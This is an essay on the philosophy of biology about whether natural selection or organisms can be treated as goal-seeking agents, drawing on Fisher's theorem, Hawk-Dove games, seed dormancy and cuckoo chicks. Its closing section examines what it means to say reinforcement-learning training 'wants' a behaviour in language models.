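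A group's success can also depend on how its members affect one another. Goodnight kept two species of flour beetle together and selected whole communities for the numbers of one species, or for how readily its members emigrated. The differences between the selected lines disappeared when he raised the species separately. When he paired each species with an unselected strain of the other, the differences in emigration returned but those in numbers did not. The change in numbers therefore depended on a combination of inherited traits in both species, which choosing the best individuals within one species would miss.

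Poultry breeding shows why this matters in practice. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, written by an advocate of group selection, describes two methods William Muir used to try to breed hens that lay more eggs. Choosing the best layer in each cage favoured aggressive hens that suppressed their neighbours' laying, and total output fell. Choosing the best cages and breeding from every hen in them raised output by 160% in six generations. However, Muir's 1996 paper reporting this increase compared the hens from the best cages with an unselected line, not with hens chosen individually. Much of the gain came from more hens surviving, as yearly deaths fell from 68% to about 9%. The hens in each cage were sisters, so some biologists prefer to call this kin selection. ProSocial World replies that they were sisters under both methods, so kinship can't explain the difference.

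These experiments show that selection between groups can work when an experimenter imposes it, but it is harder to establish whether it matters in nature. Sinervo describes a classic candidate, a gene variant in house mice called *t*. A male with one copy passes it to 85–95% of his sperm instead of half, but a male with two copies is sterile. Lewontin calculated that *t* should make up 70% of the copies of this gene in a population, whereas the observed figure was 36%. He attributed the difference to mice living in small groups, usually with two breeding males. If both males have two copies of *t*, the group dies out and its copies of *t* are lost. But in 2011 Andri Manser and colleagues studied wild mice in a Swiss barn and suggested a different cause. Females often mate with more than one male, and sperm from *t* carriers compete poorly against other sperm, which would keep *t* rare even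 if no group died out.

### How far selection raises fitness

In the simplest case, selection really does behave like a designer who improves a population at every step. Suppose that each type *i* has share *xᵢ* and a constant fitness *wᵢ*, and that offspring are copies of their parent. The type's share in the next generation is *xᵢwᵢ*/*w̄*, where *w̄* is the mean fitness. The new mean is therefore the sum of all the *xᵢwᵢ*²/*w̄*, and subtracting the old mean gives

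change in *w̄* = Var(*w*) / *w̄*

where Var(*w*) is the variance in fitness, the average squared distance from the mean. Take two types with fitnesses 1 and 2 in equal numbers. The mean is 1.5 and the variance 0.25, so the mean rises by 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17, to 1.67. One generation later it is 1.8, and it goes on approaching 2. A variance can't be negative, so under these assumptions mean fitness never falls. It stops rising when only the best of the existing types is left, even if a better one is conceivable.

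In 1930 Fisher stated a more general result, which he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection and compared to the second law of thermodynamics. According to the theorem, the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. By genetic variance he meant what geneticists now call additive variance, the part that can be predicted by adding up the average effects of separate genes. Many readers concluded that mean fitness must always rise, but George Price argued in 1972 that Fisher had claimed much less. On Price's reading, which most specialists now accept, the theorem covers only the change that selection causes by altering gene frequencies, with each gene's average effect on fitness held fixed. Fisher counted everything else as deterioration of the environment, including worse weather, tougher competitors and changes in the average effects themselves. Mean fitness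 can therefore fall while the theorem remains true. Gardner bases his case for the organism as agent on this theorem, and this use fits Price's reading well enough, because the theorem describes what selection contributes rather than where the population ends up.

Sexual inheritance can prevent a population from reaching the state a designer would choose. One version of a haemoglobin gene, S, gives people with a single copy some protection against malaria, but two copies cause sickle-cell disease. If the ordinary version is called A, the fitnesses in a malarial region might be 0.9 for people with AA, 1 for AS and 0.2 for SS. A designer would make everyone AS, giving a mean fitness of 1.

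While S is rare, nearly every copy is in an AS person, so S does better than A and spreads. As S becomes more common, a larger share of its copies end up in SS people. If S makes up a share *q* of all copies and people mate at random, the average fitness of a copy's carriers is 1 − 0.8*q* for S and 0.9 + 0.1*q* for A. The shares stop changing when these are equal, at *q* = 1/9, or about 11%. Among newborns, about 79% are then AA, 20% AS and 1% SS, and mean fitness is 0.91.

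People still differ in fitness at this point. If they reproduced by cloning, the formula above would give a rise in mean fitness from 0.911 to 0.920 in one generation. But A and S now have equal average fitness, so there is no additive variance, and Fisher's theorem correctly gives an increase of zero. The designer's population wouldn't last. When both parents are AS, on average a quarter of their children are AA, half are AS and a quarter are SS, so mean fitness would fall from 1 to about 0.78 in the next generation.

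In this example, selection has still done as well as possible, because no other share of S gives a higher mean under random mating. But this isn't true in general. P. A. P. Moran showed in 1964 that mean fitness can fall when fitness depends on combinations of genes. In a simple alga, for example, the combinations *AB* and *ab* might have fitness 1, while *Ab* and *aB* have fitness 0.5. A population with equal numbers of *AB* and *ab* has a mean fitness of 1. If the algae mate at random and the two genes reshuffle freely, a quarter of the offspring will have one of the less fit combinations, and the mean will drop to 0.875. Mean fitness can also fall in contests where the best behaviour depends on what others do.

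A new mutation can sometimes remove the limit. Some mosquitoes have a version of a gene that protects them from insecticide but lowers their fitness when there is none. In *Culex pipiens*, duplications have placed a resistant copy and an ordinary one on the same chromosome, so that a mosquito can pass on both together. A similar duplication of the haemoglobin gene might spread in the human example, but selection can't make that mutation occur, and it may never arise.

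Okasha concludes from such limits that no theorem guarantees that selection maximises fitness. According to Wilson, he reached this conclusion by examining Fisher's theorem, Grafen's formal work and Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes, in which selection pushes a population uphill towards higher mean fitness. Each depends on restrictive assumptions that don't always hold. Replacing fitness with another quantity doesn't restore the guarantee. *Genetic analysis of a population of Tribolium. IX* (Desharnais, Dennis and Costantino, 1990) tested the hypothesis that selection maximises the size at which a population settles, and found evidence against it by comparing flour-beetle populations.

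### What selection explains about one cactus

If a gardener made spiny cacti by hand, that would explain both why the garden has spiny cacti and why each one has spines. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that natural selection explains only the make-up of a population. He imagined a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. This rule explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but it doesn't explain why Sam, one of the children, can, which is because of what he has learned. Without the rule, Sam would read just as well, but he would have some classmates who couldn't.

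Karen Neander replied in 1988, and again in 1995, that selection sorts existing variants and, over many generations, also affects which new ones are likely to arise. Suppose that a trait requires two mutations, each of which occurs once in a million births, in a population with a million births per generation. If only one individual in each generation has the first mutation, an individual with both will appear about once in a million generations. If selection has spread the first mutation to everyone, an individual with both will appear about once a generation. So selection helps to explain why the trait came into existence, as well as why it became common.

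Sober answered that this still does not explain why a particular individual has the trait. On his view, a cactus has spines because it inherited certain genes and developed in a certain way. Some philosophers who side with him add that if selection had favoured smooth plants, different plants would have bred and this cactus would never have existed, rather than existing without spines. Neander's supporters doubt that the answer should depend on what makes a cactus the same individual, and they think it natural to say that an organism has a complex trait because selection assembled the genes for it in its ancestors.

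Much of this disagreement goes away if one specifies the question. A doctor may ask why a particular child has sickle-cell disease. Malaria explains why the S version is common in the region, and so why two carriers were likely to meet. It doesn't explain why this child received S from both parents when her brother didn't, which was a matter of chance. Neander's argument does show that selection resembles a designer more than an admissions officer does, since selection makes further improvements more likely. But "selection gave this cactus its spines" is still shorthand for an account of the cactus's ancestors, even though it literally suggests that selection did something to this plant.

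### Whether such language misleads learners

Okasha's complaint that talk of selection as an agent makes evolution seem directed is partly a claim about psychology. The closest experimental evidence is about describing animals, rather than selection, in agential terms. In *Anthropomorphizing Science*, Legare, Lane and Evans (2013) gave 88 children aged 5 to 12 accounts of how animals had changed over time, based on what the animals wanted, what they needed to survive, or an accurate description of natural selection. Children who heard about the animals' wants were the least likely to give a scientifically accurate interpretation. Those who heard about needs did about as well as those who heard about natural selection.

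This is evidence against telling children that animals changed because they wanted to, which takes organism-as-agent reasoning literally. The experiment did not test phrases such as "natural selection designed the eye", and it does not show that every purposive description does harm. Legare and colleagues suggest that thinking about needs may help children towards an evolutionary explanation. That seems possible, but a child who learns that giraffes needed long necks may still believe that the need produced them.

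Avoiding certain words might not help much if the tendency comes from somewhere else. Kelemen (2012) argues that many misunderstandings of evolution grow out of a habit, already present in preschool children, of explaining things by their function. She and her colleagues have had some success teaching natural selection to children aged five to eight with picture books about an invented animal, in which individuals differ and some survive better than others when their food changes. *Changing Minds With the Story of Adaptation* (2016) mentions ambiguous or misleading textbook language as one of several possible obstacles, along with religious objections, and notes that biology teachers often share their pupils' misunderstandings. With so many possible causes, we can learn little about the effect of a metaphor from a class's poor grasp of evolution.

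Advanced education reduces the tendency without removing it. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), Kelemen and two colleagues asked scientists at leading American universities to judge whether explanations of natural phenomena were true. Some explanations wrongly gave a purpose, for example that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. The scientists accepted fewer of these than undergraduates did, but they accepted more when rushed than when they had time, even though they still did well on the control questions. In a second study they did no better than humanities scholars. The participants were not evolutionary biologists, and the questions were not about natural selection. Still, the results give some reason to think that people who can explain that "Mother Nature" is only a metaphor may not always treat it as one when they are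 in a hurry.

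## Cases where the two forms of reasoning give different answers

The two forms of reasoning can lead to different predictions, so a biologist sometimes has to choose between them, even one who keeps an animal's motives apart from its history and never credits selection with foresight. Okasha gives two main reasons to doubt that selection works like a rational chooser. A trait's fitness may depend on how common the trait is, as when animals fight over a prize, and the environment may change from one generation to the next, as it does for seeds in an unreliable climate.

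### Hawks and Doves

Male rattlesnakes wrestle over females without biting each other, and many other animals hold back when they fight their own kind. Biologists once commonly explained this as a benefit to the species, which would lose many members if every dispute ended in serious injury. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), John Maynard Smith and George Price argued that holding back can also benefit the individual. They used a computer to simulate contests between animals that followed different rules, and Maynard Smith later reduced the problem to a game in which each animal follows one of two rules. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, while a Dove only threatens, and runs away if its opponent attacks.

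Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning the prize adds two offspring and an injury reduces offspring by four. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize or getting hurt, so the average change for each is (2 − 4)/2 = −1 offspring. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the whole prize. When two Doves meet, each gets the prize half the time.

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
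| --- | --- | --- |
| A Hawk gets | −1 | 2 |
| A Dove gets | 0 | 1 |

An animal choosing for itself would play Hawk in a population of Doves, because a Hawk gets 2 against a Dove and a Dove gets only 1. It would play Dove in a population of Hawks, because a Dove gets 0 against a Hawk and a Hawk gets −1. If opponents meet at random and a share *h* of them are Hawks, a Hawk gets 2 − 3*h* on average and a Dove gets 1 − *h*. These are equal when half the animals are Hawks, and every animal then gets 0.5 on average. Doves do better when there are more Hawks than that, and Hawks do better when there are fewer. So if offspring play the same strategy as their parents, selection takes the population to the same half-and-half mixture that animals choosing for themselves would settle on.

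A designer who wanted to maximize the animals' mean payoff would make them all Doves. The mean payoff is 1 − 2*h*², where *h* is the proportion of Hawks, so it is 1 when there are no Hawks and 0.5 when half the animals are Hawks. If a few Hawks appear among the Doves, they spread, and the mean payoff falls in every generation until the mixture settles.

Game theorists call such a resting point a Nash equilibrium, where each player does the best it can given what the others do. The philosopher Jonathan Birch notes in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that mean fitness is rarely maximised at a Nash equilibrium and is sometimes minimised there. Sarkar (2014), in *Formal Darwinism*, thinks it implausible that selection as designer maximises any other quantity closely related to fitness when fitness depends on how common different traits are.

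The two forms of reasoning also lead to different predictions about what happens when the cost of injury rises. The choosers' share of Hawks is the value of the prize divided by the cost of injury, so raising the cost from 4 to 8 lowers the share from a half to a quarter. The designer wants no Hawks at either cost. A biologist can therefore compare populations that differ in how dangerous their fights are, which is easier than measuring payoffs exactly. Gardner says that biologists use such models to make these comparisons, while accepting that no real population is truly at equilibrium.

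The designer's answer can still be right if animals don't meet at random. Suppose a third of an animal's meetings are always with its own type and the rest are with random members of the population. Any Hawks then do worse than Doves on average because they fight each other so often, and selection removes them. In a group of clones, every animal meets its own type, which fits Gardner's rule that a group can count as an agent when there is no selection within it.

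### Seeds that wait for a better year

In the Hawk and Dove game, the individual chooser gets the right answer. With seeds, it seems to get the wrong one.

In many annual plants, some seeds stay dormant in the soil through the first year, even when conditions are good. Dan Cohen's *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966) models a plant whose seeds either germinate and produce new seeds in numbers that depend on the weather, or stay dormant and slowly die off. It derives the fraction that should germinate to maximize the long-run growth rate of the plant's line.

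This example uses invented numbers. A seed that germinates leaves four seeds in a good year and none in a bad one. A dormant seed always survives, so it leaves one seed, itself. Good and bad years are equally likely, and a seed gets no cue about which is coming.

A seed treated as an agent maximizing its expected number of offspring should germinate, since it can expect two seeds by germinating and only one by waiting. But if every seed in a line does this, the line dies out in the first bad year. After ten years, the expected number of descendants per seed is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, but the probability of having any is only 1 in 1,024, in which case there are more than a million. Lewontin and Cohen (1969), in *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment*, showed that a population's expected size can grow without limit while its extinction becomes almost certain.

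If a fraction *g* of a line's seeds germinates each year, the line multiplies by 1 + 3*g* in a good year and by 1 − *g* in a bad one. Over many years, about half of them good, its growth per year is the geometric mean of these two numbers, which is the square root of their product.

| Fraction germinating | Growth in a good year | Growth in a bad year | Ordinary average | Long-run growth per year |
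| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One third | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| One half | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.12 |
| Two thirds | 3 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1 |
| All | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The ordinary average rises with each row of the table, but long-run growth is highest when a third of the seeds germinate. A line in which two thirds germinate has a higher average but doesn't grow in the long run. If good years have probability *p* and a germinating seed leaves *Y* seeds in a good year, the best fraction is *p* − (1 − *p*)/(*Y* − 1). With a yield of 100 instead of 4, the best fraction is 49.5%. Rees (1994) reports Cohen's general result that, for plants with large yields, the best fraction is close to the chance of a good year.

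The two answers differ because all the seeds face the same weather. If each seed landed in its own patch of ground, and half the patches were good every year, a large line whose seeds all germinated would double every year, and the seed's rule of maximising its expected offspring would be correct. When the weather is shared, the line in which a third of the seeds germinate eventually outnumbers any other. Selection therefore favours the strategy that someone designing a line of plants to last would choose over the one that maximises a seed's expected offspring.

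### Correcting the seed's goal

For decades, biologists took examples like this to show that no simple description of the individual as a maximising agent works in a changing environment. Grafen (1999) argued in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* that they had given the agent the wrong goal. Long-run success depends on an individual's share of the next generation. One offspring is 10% of a population of ten, but a thousand offspring are only 0.1% of a population of a million. An individual should therefore maximise its expected relative fitness, where relative fitness is its number of offspring divided by the population's average for that year.

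If a third of the seeds in a large population germinate, the average seed leaves two seeds in a good year and two thirds of a seed in a bad one.

| | Relative fitness in a good year | Relative fitness in a bad year | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germinating seed | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Dormant seed | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 | 1 ÷ 0.67 = 1.5 | 1 |

With this goal, a seed has no reason to prefer either option when a third of the population germinates. If half germinated instead, a germinating seed's expected relative fitness would be 0.8 and a dormant seed's would be 1.2, so a seed should stay dormant. If none germinated, a seed that did would have an expected relative fitness of 2. A third is the only proportion at which no seed could gain by switching. As in the Hawk and Dove game, the best choice depends on what the others do.

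Grafen derived relative fitness from the way types become more or less common in a population, not by fitting it to the germination rates of real plants, so this is not another case of inventing a constraint after a failed prediction. Relative fitness always gives the same answer as the geometric mean, so no observation of seeds could favour one calculation over the other.

The corrected goal handles new situations without further repair. Grafen cites work by Haccou and Iwasa on organisms with partial information about coming conditions. Such organisms should maximise expected relative fitness given what they know. Suppose, again with invented figures, that mild and hard winters are equally likely, and that a good year follows 80% of mild winters but 20% of hard ones. About 73% of the seeds should then germinate after a mild winter and none after a hard one, which raises long-run growth from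 1.15 to about 1.40 a year.

Grafen also wants biologists to drop the usual name for the seeds' behaviour, "bet-hedging", because it suggests that an organism accepts fewer offspring on average in exchange for less variation. He imagines a mother who can produce offspring suited to wet years or to dry ones. She might divide her effort equally between the two kinds, or toss a coin to decide which to favour. Tossing a coin makes her own success more variable, but if every mother tosses separately, the results even out across the population and neither policy has an advantage. So variation in an individual's number of offspring does not matter in itself. Variation in the total for all bearers of a genotype does matter, but Grafen points out that these organisms do not make decisions as a group.

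Some biologists had even suggested that the less successful offspring of such a mother sacrifice themselves for their siblings. A dormant seed might seem to do this, since it leaves one descendant on average while a germinating seed leaves two. But the two have equal relative fitness on average, because the dormant seed's one descendant makes up a much larger share of the population in a year when most of the others have died.

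This lets us still treat the organism as an agent, but if the agent is indifferent between its options, its preferences can't explain why a third of the seeds germinate. A third germinate because selection acts against any population that departs from that fraction. Grafen's argument also assumes that if mutations can produce two kinds of behaviour, they can produce any random mixture of the two. He calls this assumption untrue but often reasonable. If seeds could evolve only to germinate always or never, the population might settle at a different fraction.

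### Whether the agent needs selection to maximise anything

Grafen explains why biologists long expected the two forms of reasoning to agree. Fisher and Sewall Wright both hoped to show that selection increases mean fitness. If it does, and a population has stopped evolving, then small changes can't raise mean fitness any further, and it seems to follow that each organism is as well adapted as it can be. Mean fitness would then be both the quantity that selection increases in the population and the goal that each individual pursues. When fitness depends on what others do, the two differ, and there may be no quantity that selection increases.

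Birch therefore separates claims about a population's mean fitness from claims about what each individual does. He divides each kind into claims about where evolution stops and claims about the direction in which it moves. Organism-as-agent reasoning about a settled population requires only that no individual could do better with another available option. This condition holds in the Hawk and Dove game, even though mean fitness has fallen by the time the population settles.

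Treating selection as a designer can also give the right answer where treating the organism as an agent fails. In the earlier example of sickle-cell disease, selection raised mean fitness as far as random mating allows, but about 1% of newborns had two copies of the S version and a fitness of only 0.2. A designer limited by random mating would produce this population, but a person who could choose any of the combinations would not choose two copies of S.

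Peter Hammerstein has suggested that such failures are temporary. He compares an evolving population to a streetcar, which may make several stops that depend on genetic details before it reaches the last one. There, he argues, organisms are playing best responses to one another. The haemoglobin duplication described earlier might move a population on from an earlier stop, but such a mutation may take a very long time to arise, so a population that biologists study today may still be at one of those stops.

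Grafen tried to give organism-as-agent reasoning a general basis in a project he calls formal Darwinism. In *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program* (2002), he takes a large class of models of changing gene frequencies, pairs each with a problem in which an individual chooses among options to maximise something, and proves links between the two. For example, if every individual has chosen the best option, no gene is expected to change in frequency and no available alternative would spread if it appeared. Conversely, if both conditions hold, every individual has chosen the best option.

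Such links would let a biologist move between population genetics and the language of choice without relying on analogy alone. In *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, Okasha and Paternotte say they are broadly sympathetic to this aim. Birch agrees that the project connects gene frequencies with optimal choice, but denies that it establishes a biologically significant principle of maximisation. The example above shows part of the difficulty. It gives a way to recognise a population in which every member has chosen well, but doesn't imply that populations will reach that state.

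### What Fisher's theorem says about the agent

Gardner thinks Okasha's criticisms of Fisher's theorem miss its importance. In his view, the theorem is valuable because it identifies the individual organism as the agent and its fitness as the goal (or its inclusive fitness, where relatives interact).

The Hawk and Dove game shows why this reading is attractive. Suppose that every animal leaves five offspring in addition to its payoff from contests, and that a quarter of the animals are Hawks. Hawks then leave 6.25 offspring on average and Doves 5.75, for a mean of 5.875. After one generation, Hawks make up 26.6% of the population. If each type still left as many offspring as before, the mean would rise to 5.883, and this rise is the effect of selection as the theorem defines it. In fact the mean falls to 5.859, because both types now meet more Hawks. The theorem's measure of selection therefore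 reflects the gain from playing Hawk when others' behaviour stays the same, which is also the gain an animal would consider if it were choosing for itself.

But the theorem doesn't show that the organism is the only candidate. Gardner himself applies the same approach to genes, and concludes that a gene is like a miniature organism whose goal is inclusive fitness. By a gene he means a particular piece of DNA, not every copy of a given version. His example is David Haig's work on conflicts between the genes an offspring gets from its father and those it gets from its mother. The same version of a gene may come from the father in one body and the mother in another, so only a particular piece of DNA can be on one side of such a conflict. Another version of the theorem underlies his rule about groups.

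It therefore seems too strong to say that the theorem shows which entity is the agent. Once a biologist has chosen to consider a gene, an organism or a group, she can use the theorem to decide what goal to assign to it. But the right choice for a particular trait depends on facts about that trait, such as whether the genes that affect it gain from the same outcome, and those facts don't follow from a theorem about selection in general.

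Okasha therefore concludes, in a line that Wilson quotes, that biologists must justify the expectation of good adaptation "on empirical rather than theoretical grounds". Birch reaches much the same position. He suggests looking for principles that hold under certain conditions, rather than a universal principle, and then showing that those conditions held when a particular trait evolved. For the great tits, this would mean showing that females with larger or smaller clutches left fewer breeding offspring, and that variation in clutch size was heritable. It would be enough that the other clutch sizes were available and did worse, even if selection does not always maximise something.

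### Restating what a cuckoo chick wants

A biologist who says that X wants Y can check whether the phrase means anything definite by restating it in three steps:

1. Name the subject. X might be an individual animal, one of its genes, its group or natural selection itself.
2. Say whether the claim is about history or about present workings.
3. Say what observation would show that the claim is false.

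Wilson's example of a plant that "tolerates" male sterility fails at the third step, because one could say that any plant that turned out to be sterile "tolerates" its sterility.

The common cuckoo is a harder case. It lays its eggs in other birds' nests, and soon after hatching, the blind and naked chick pushes out the other eggs and chicks. The physician Edward Jenner watched a newly hatched cuckoo do this in June 1787. It got a young hedge-sparrow onto its back, climbed backwards up the side of the nest and threw the bird over the edge (*Observations on the Natural History of the Cuckoo*, 1788). A biologist might say the chick wants the nest to itself.

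The subject of the sentence is the chick. As a claim about history, the sentence means that emptying the nest evolved because chicks that did so got more food and left more descendants. That claim would be doubtful if chicks that shared a nest did as well as those that had it to themselves, or if the effort of emptying the nest harmed chicks more than the extra food helped them.

Anderson, Moskát and colleagues (2009), in *Egg Eviction Imposes a Recoverable Cost of Virulence in Chicks*, measured how evicting eggs affected cuckoo chicks in the nests of great reed warblers in Hungary. They left the hosts' eggs in 21 nests and removed them from 17 others, so that the cuckoos there had nothing to evict. At six to eight days old, the chicks with no eggs to evict were 4.8 grams heavier on average, but the difference had disappeared by the time they left the nest. Predators took 8 of 15 nests in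 which chicks had evicted eggs and 3 of 14 in which they had not. This difference was not statistically significant, but with so few nests the experiment could easily have missed a real danger. As evidence that eviction benefits the chick, Anderson and colleagues cite studies in which cuckoos that shared a nest grew more slowly or very often died. These studies support the historical claim, although they are of living cuckoos and not of those in which the behaviour first spread.

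As a claim about present workings, "the chick wants the nest to itself" means that the chick's behaviour aims at being alone there. One can test this by changing what is in the nest. When Jenner put an egg in a nest that a chick had just cleared, the chick threw it out too. When two cuckoos hatched in the same nest, each carried the other nearly to the top several times before the larger threw out the smaller the next afternoon. A goal such as "get rid of the hosts' young" is therefore too narrow, because a chick will also throw out another cuckoo.

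A goal such as "get rid of rivals" fits the substitutions less well. In experiments with redstarts, researchers kept returning artificial eggs after the chicks had thrown them out. The chicks went on evicting them, although an artificial egg will never hatch or compete for food. *The cost of virulence*, by Grim, Rutila and colleagues, reports that chicks spared this work grew about 20–30% better during the eviction period.

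The chick's behaviour as it gets older counts against the idea that it wants to be rid of rivals and mistakes the artificial egg for one. Jenner found that the urge to evict faded after the first few days and had gone by about the twelfth, though Anderson and colleagues say it typically disappears by the fifth. He found one cuckoo, nearly a fortnight old, sitting on two hedge-sparrow eggs, at least one of which contained a live embryo. A chick that still wanted to be rid of rivals would be unlikely to keep those eggs warm.

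A better description of how the chick works now is that for its first several days it heaves out any egg or chick-sized object it finds beside it. Finding young chicks that regularly throw out real eggs but leave artificial ones would refute this. The description may still be too simple, because Jenner often saw chicks of nine or ten days remove a nestling but leave an egg he had put in at the same time. They might have been responding to movement, warmth or weight. An experimenter could find out by offering chicks of that age warm and cold models, some still and some moving, all of the same size and weight.

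Jenner also used selection-as-designer language, seventy years before Darwin and Wallace published their theory. He wrote that the hollow in a newly hatched cuckoo's broad back "seems formed by nature for the design of" holding an egg or nestling securely. Restated as a claim about the history of cuckoos, this means that chicks with hollower backs evicted more successfully and so left more descendants. The claim would be doubtful if chicks with flatter backs cleared their nests just as easily. Jenner's observation that the hollow fills up by about the twelfth day, when the urge to evict ends, fits the claim but doesn't establish it.

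Thinking about a designer also raises the question of why the mother cuckoo does not remove all the host's eggs herself, which is easy to miss if one considers only the chick. She already removes one or more when she lays her own, and she seems much better equipped than a blind hatchling to remove the rest. Anderson and colleagues explain that hosts typically abandon a nest that contains only a single foreign egg. The remaining eggs therefore have to stay until the cuckoo hatches, and after that, the chick loses food each day it shares the nest. If hosts incubated a lone cuckoo egg as readily as a full clutch, biologists would need another explanation for why the mother leaves the host's eggs for her chick to remove.

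## What "training wants X" means in machine learning

Anyone testing the claim "the chick wants the nest to itself" first has to say who or what does the wanting. People who talk about AI systems often skip this step. Suppose a company is training a language model to write working software. The model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters, and it has already learned to predict text. The company gives it thousands of programming tasks. A script tests each attempt and awards 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. Another program then adjusts the parameters so that the model more often does what it did in the attempts that scored well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning, and the score is called the reward.

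An engineer at the company might say that training wants code that passes the tests. She could be talking about the developers, the training process or the trained model. The developers intend to make software that works. The training process has no intentions; it computes scores and changes parameters, and would do so even if the tests were nonsense. The trained model may or may not want something, and we would need evidence about the model itself to find out.

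Biology has no counterpart to the developers, because nobody set up natural selection to get spiny cacti. The nearest thing is an experiment like Wade's, in which he chose a rule that favoured small groups of beetles, and the beetles ate one another's eggs. Wade is easy to distinguish from his rule and from the beetles, but it is easier to confuse AI developers with the training process or the model, partly because a language model can talk about its training as fluently as the people who designed it.

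### One step of reinforcement learning

In the simplest case the model chooses from a fixed list of actions. It has a number for each action *a*, called a logit and written *y*(*a*) here, and a rule called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

*p*(*a*) = exp(*y*(*a*)) / (sum of exp(*y*(*b*)) over all actions *b*)

The model draws an action *a* at random with these probabilities and receives its reward *R*(*a*). The algorithm subtracts *R̄*, the average reward the model currently gets, from *R*(*a*). According to *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025), the logit of the chosen action then changes by *η*(1 − *p*(*a*)) times this difference, where *η* is a small number called the learning rate. Every other action's logit moves the opposite way, by *η* times its own probability times the same difference, and all the changes add up to zero.

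To find the expected change in one action's logit, we average over everything the model might have drawn. The differences from the average reward cancel out across all draws, which leaves

expected change in *y*(*a*) = *η* *p*(*a*)(*R*(*a*) − *R̄*)

So the expected push on an action depends on how much better than average it scores and on how often the model already does it. The next table uses invented numbers and leaves out *η*.

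| Action | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average | Expected push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| C | 0.000001 | 100 | 99.5 | 0.0001 |

C scores a hundred times as much as A, but the expected push towards it is about 2,500 times weaker. Even that figure is misleading, because it is an average of rare large pushes and, far more often, no push at all. If the model draws 10,000 actions with these probabilities, there is about a 1% chance that C is among them. In the other 99% of cases, the algorithm gets no information that C exists.

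Learning makes C even rarer. With a learning rate of 0.1, A reaches a probability of 99% after roughly 540 draws. By then C's probability has fallen to about one in five million, because raising A's probability lowers the probability of everything else. Over 10,000 draws with learning, the chance of ever seeing C is about 0.1%. If the model drew C at the start, that one update would raise C's probability to about 75%, though many practical algorithms limit how far one sample can move the model. Someone who looked only at the rewards and said that "training wants C" would therefore nearly always predict the wrong behaviour.

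The prediction would hold if the algorithm could follow the expected change exactly, without drawing samples. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove that the probability of every option with less than the highest reward would then eventually shrink towards zero. In this example, C would overtake A after about 40 million updates.

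### One network instead of a population

C would fare quite differently under natural selection, if the population contained it. A rare type multiplies as fast as a common one of equal fitness, according to the formula for the spread of spiny cacti. If A, B and C were types in a very large population, with fitnesses of 1, 0 and 100, C would go from one in a million to 0.02% after one generation, 2% after two and 67% after three.

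The softmax update differs from this by the extra factor *p*(*a*), which makes rare actions slow to become more likely. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) demonstrate the effect with a coin-matching game. The learner wins by choosing the same side as an opponent who plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails from then on. By the time the opponent switches, the softmax learner has made tails so improbable that it is slow to return to it. When Hennes and colleagues added a third option that always loses, the learner's shortfall against the best single choice grew in proportion to the length of the game. The shortfall stayed constant under multiplicative weights, the rule that resembles gene frequencies in a sexual population. Hennes and colleagues then removed the extra factor from the standard algorithm by changing one line.

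No such change removes one difference between selection and training. Selection alters the make-up of a population whose members each have their own genes, so a biologist can count the spiny cacti and the smooth ones, whereas training usually alters a single network. The algorithm calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each parameter to raise the expected reward, and it moves all the parameters slightly at once. Nothing has to die or leave offspring. Because the same parameters produce all of the model's behaviour, strengthening one response can strengthen or weaken others that the model never tried. C might become more likely without ever being drawn if it resembled A.

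Evolution and training can be very close mathematically. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, points out that his formula applies equally to the average of a population and to a single set of parameters. As the members of a population become more alike, the statistical relation between their traits and their fitness turns into a gradient. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) describes earlier work in which a class of evolutionary algorithms, based on a model from population genetics, becomes equivalent in a limit to stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training networks. An argument about evolution may carry over to training if it relies only on these equations, but one that relies on rival individuals, such as the argument that unrestrained birds outbreed restrained ones, needs a counterpart to those birds in the network.

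### What the phrase can stand for

"Training wants X" is acceptable shorthand for a claim about updates, namely that the model does X fairly often during training and scores above its average when it does. Someone with the training records can check both conditions.

Even in this modest sense, training may "want" something that the reward doesn't specify. Barzdukas and colleagues taught a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. At first, the model used each name about half the time. They then ran reinforcement learning only on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although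 the questions were the same apart from the label.

One could say that training "wanted" Alice, since answering as Alice scored above average. But it would be wrong to say that training "wanted" the model to refuse B questions, because none appeared in that stage. The researchers had built the model so that the refusals came with Alice. As far as anyone knows, real models don't contain such neatly defined characters, so the experiment shows only that training can bring about a behavior it never rewarded.

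Crediting training with foresight is the same mistake as crediting evolution with it. Training can reinforce a step that helps later in the same attempt. If a model plans before it writes code, and the code then passes, the update strengthens the planning too, much as selection favours squirrels that bury nuts. But the update can't favour careful planning in preparation for next month's longer tasks. The developers can, since they know what those tasks are. They can also write out an example of C and train the model to imitate it, after which C is no longer rare. When somebody says that training "will see to it" that a model learns something, they may mean that a developer will.

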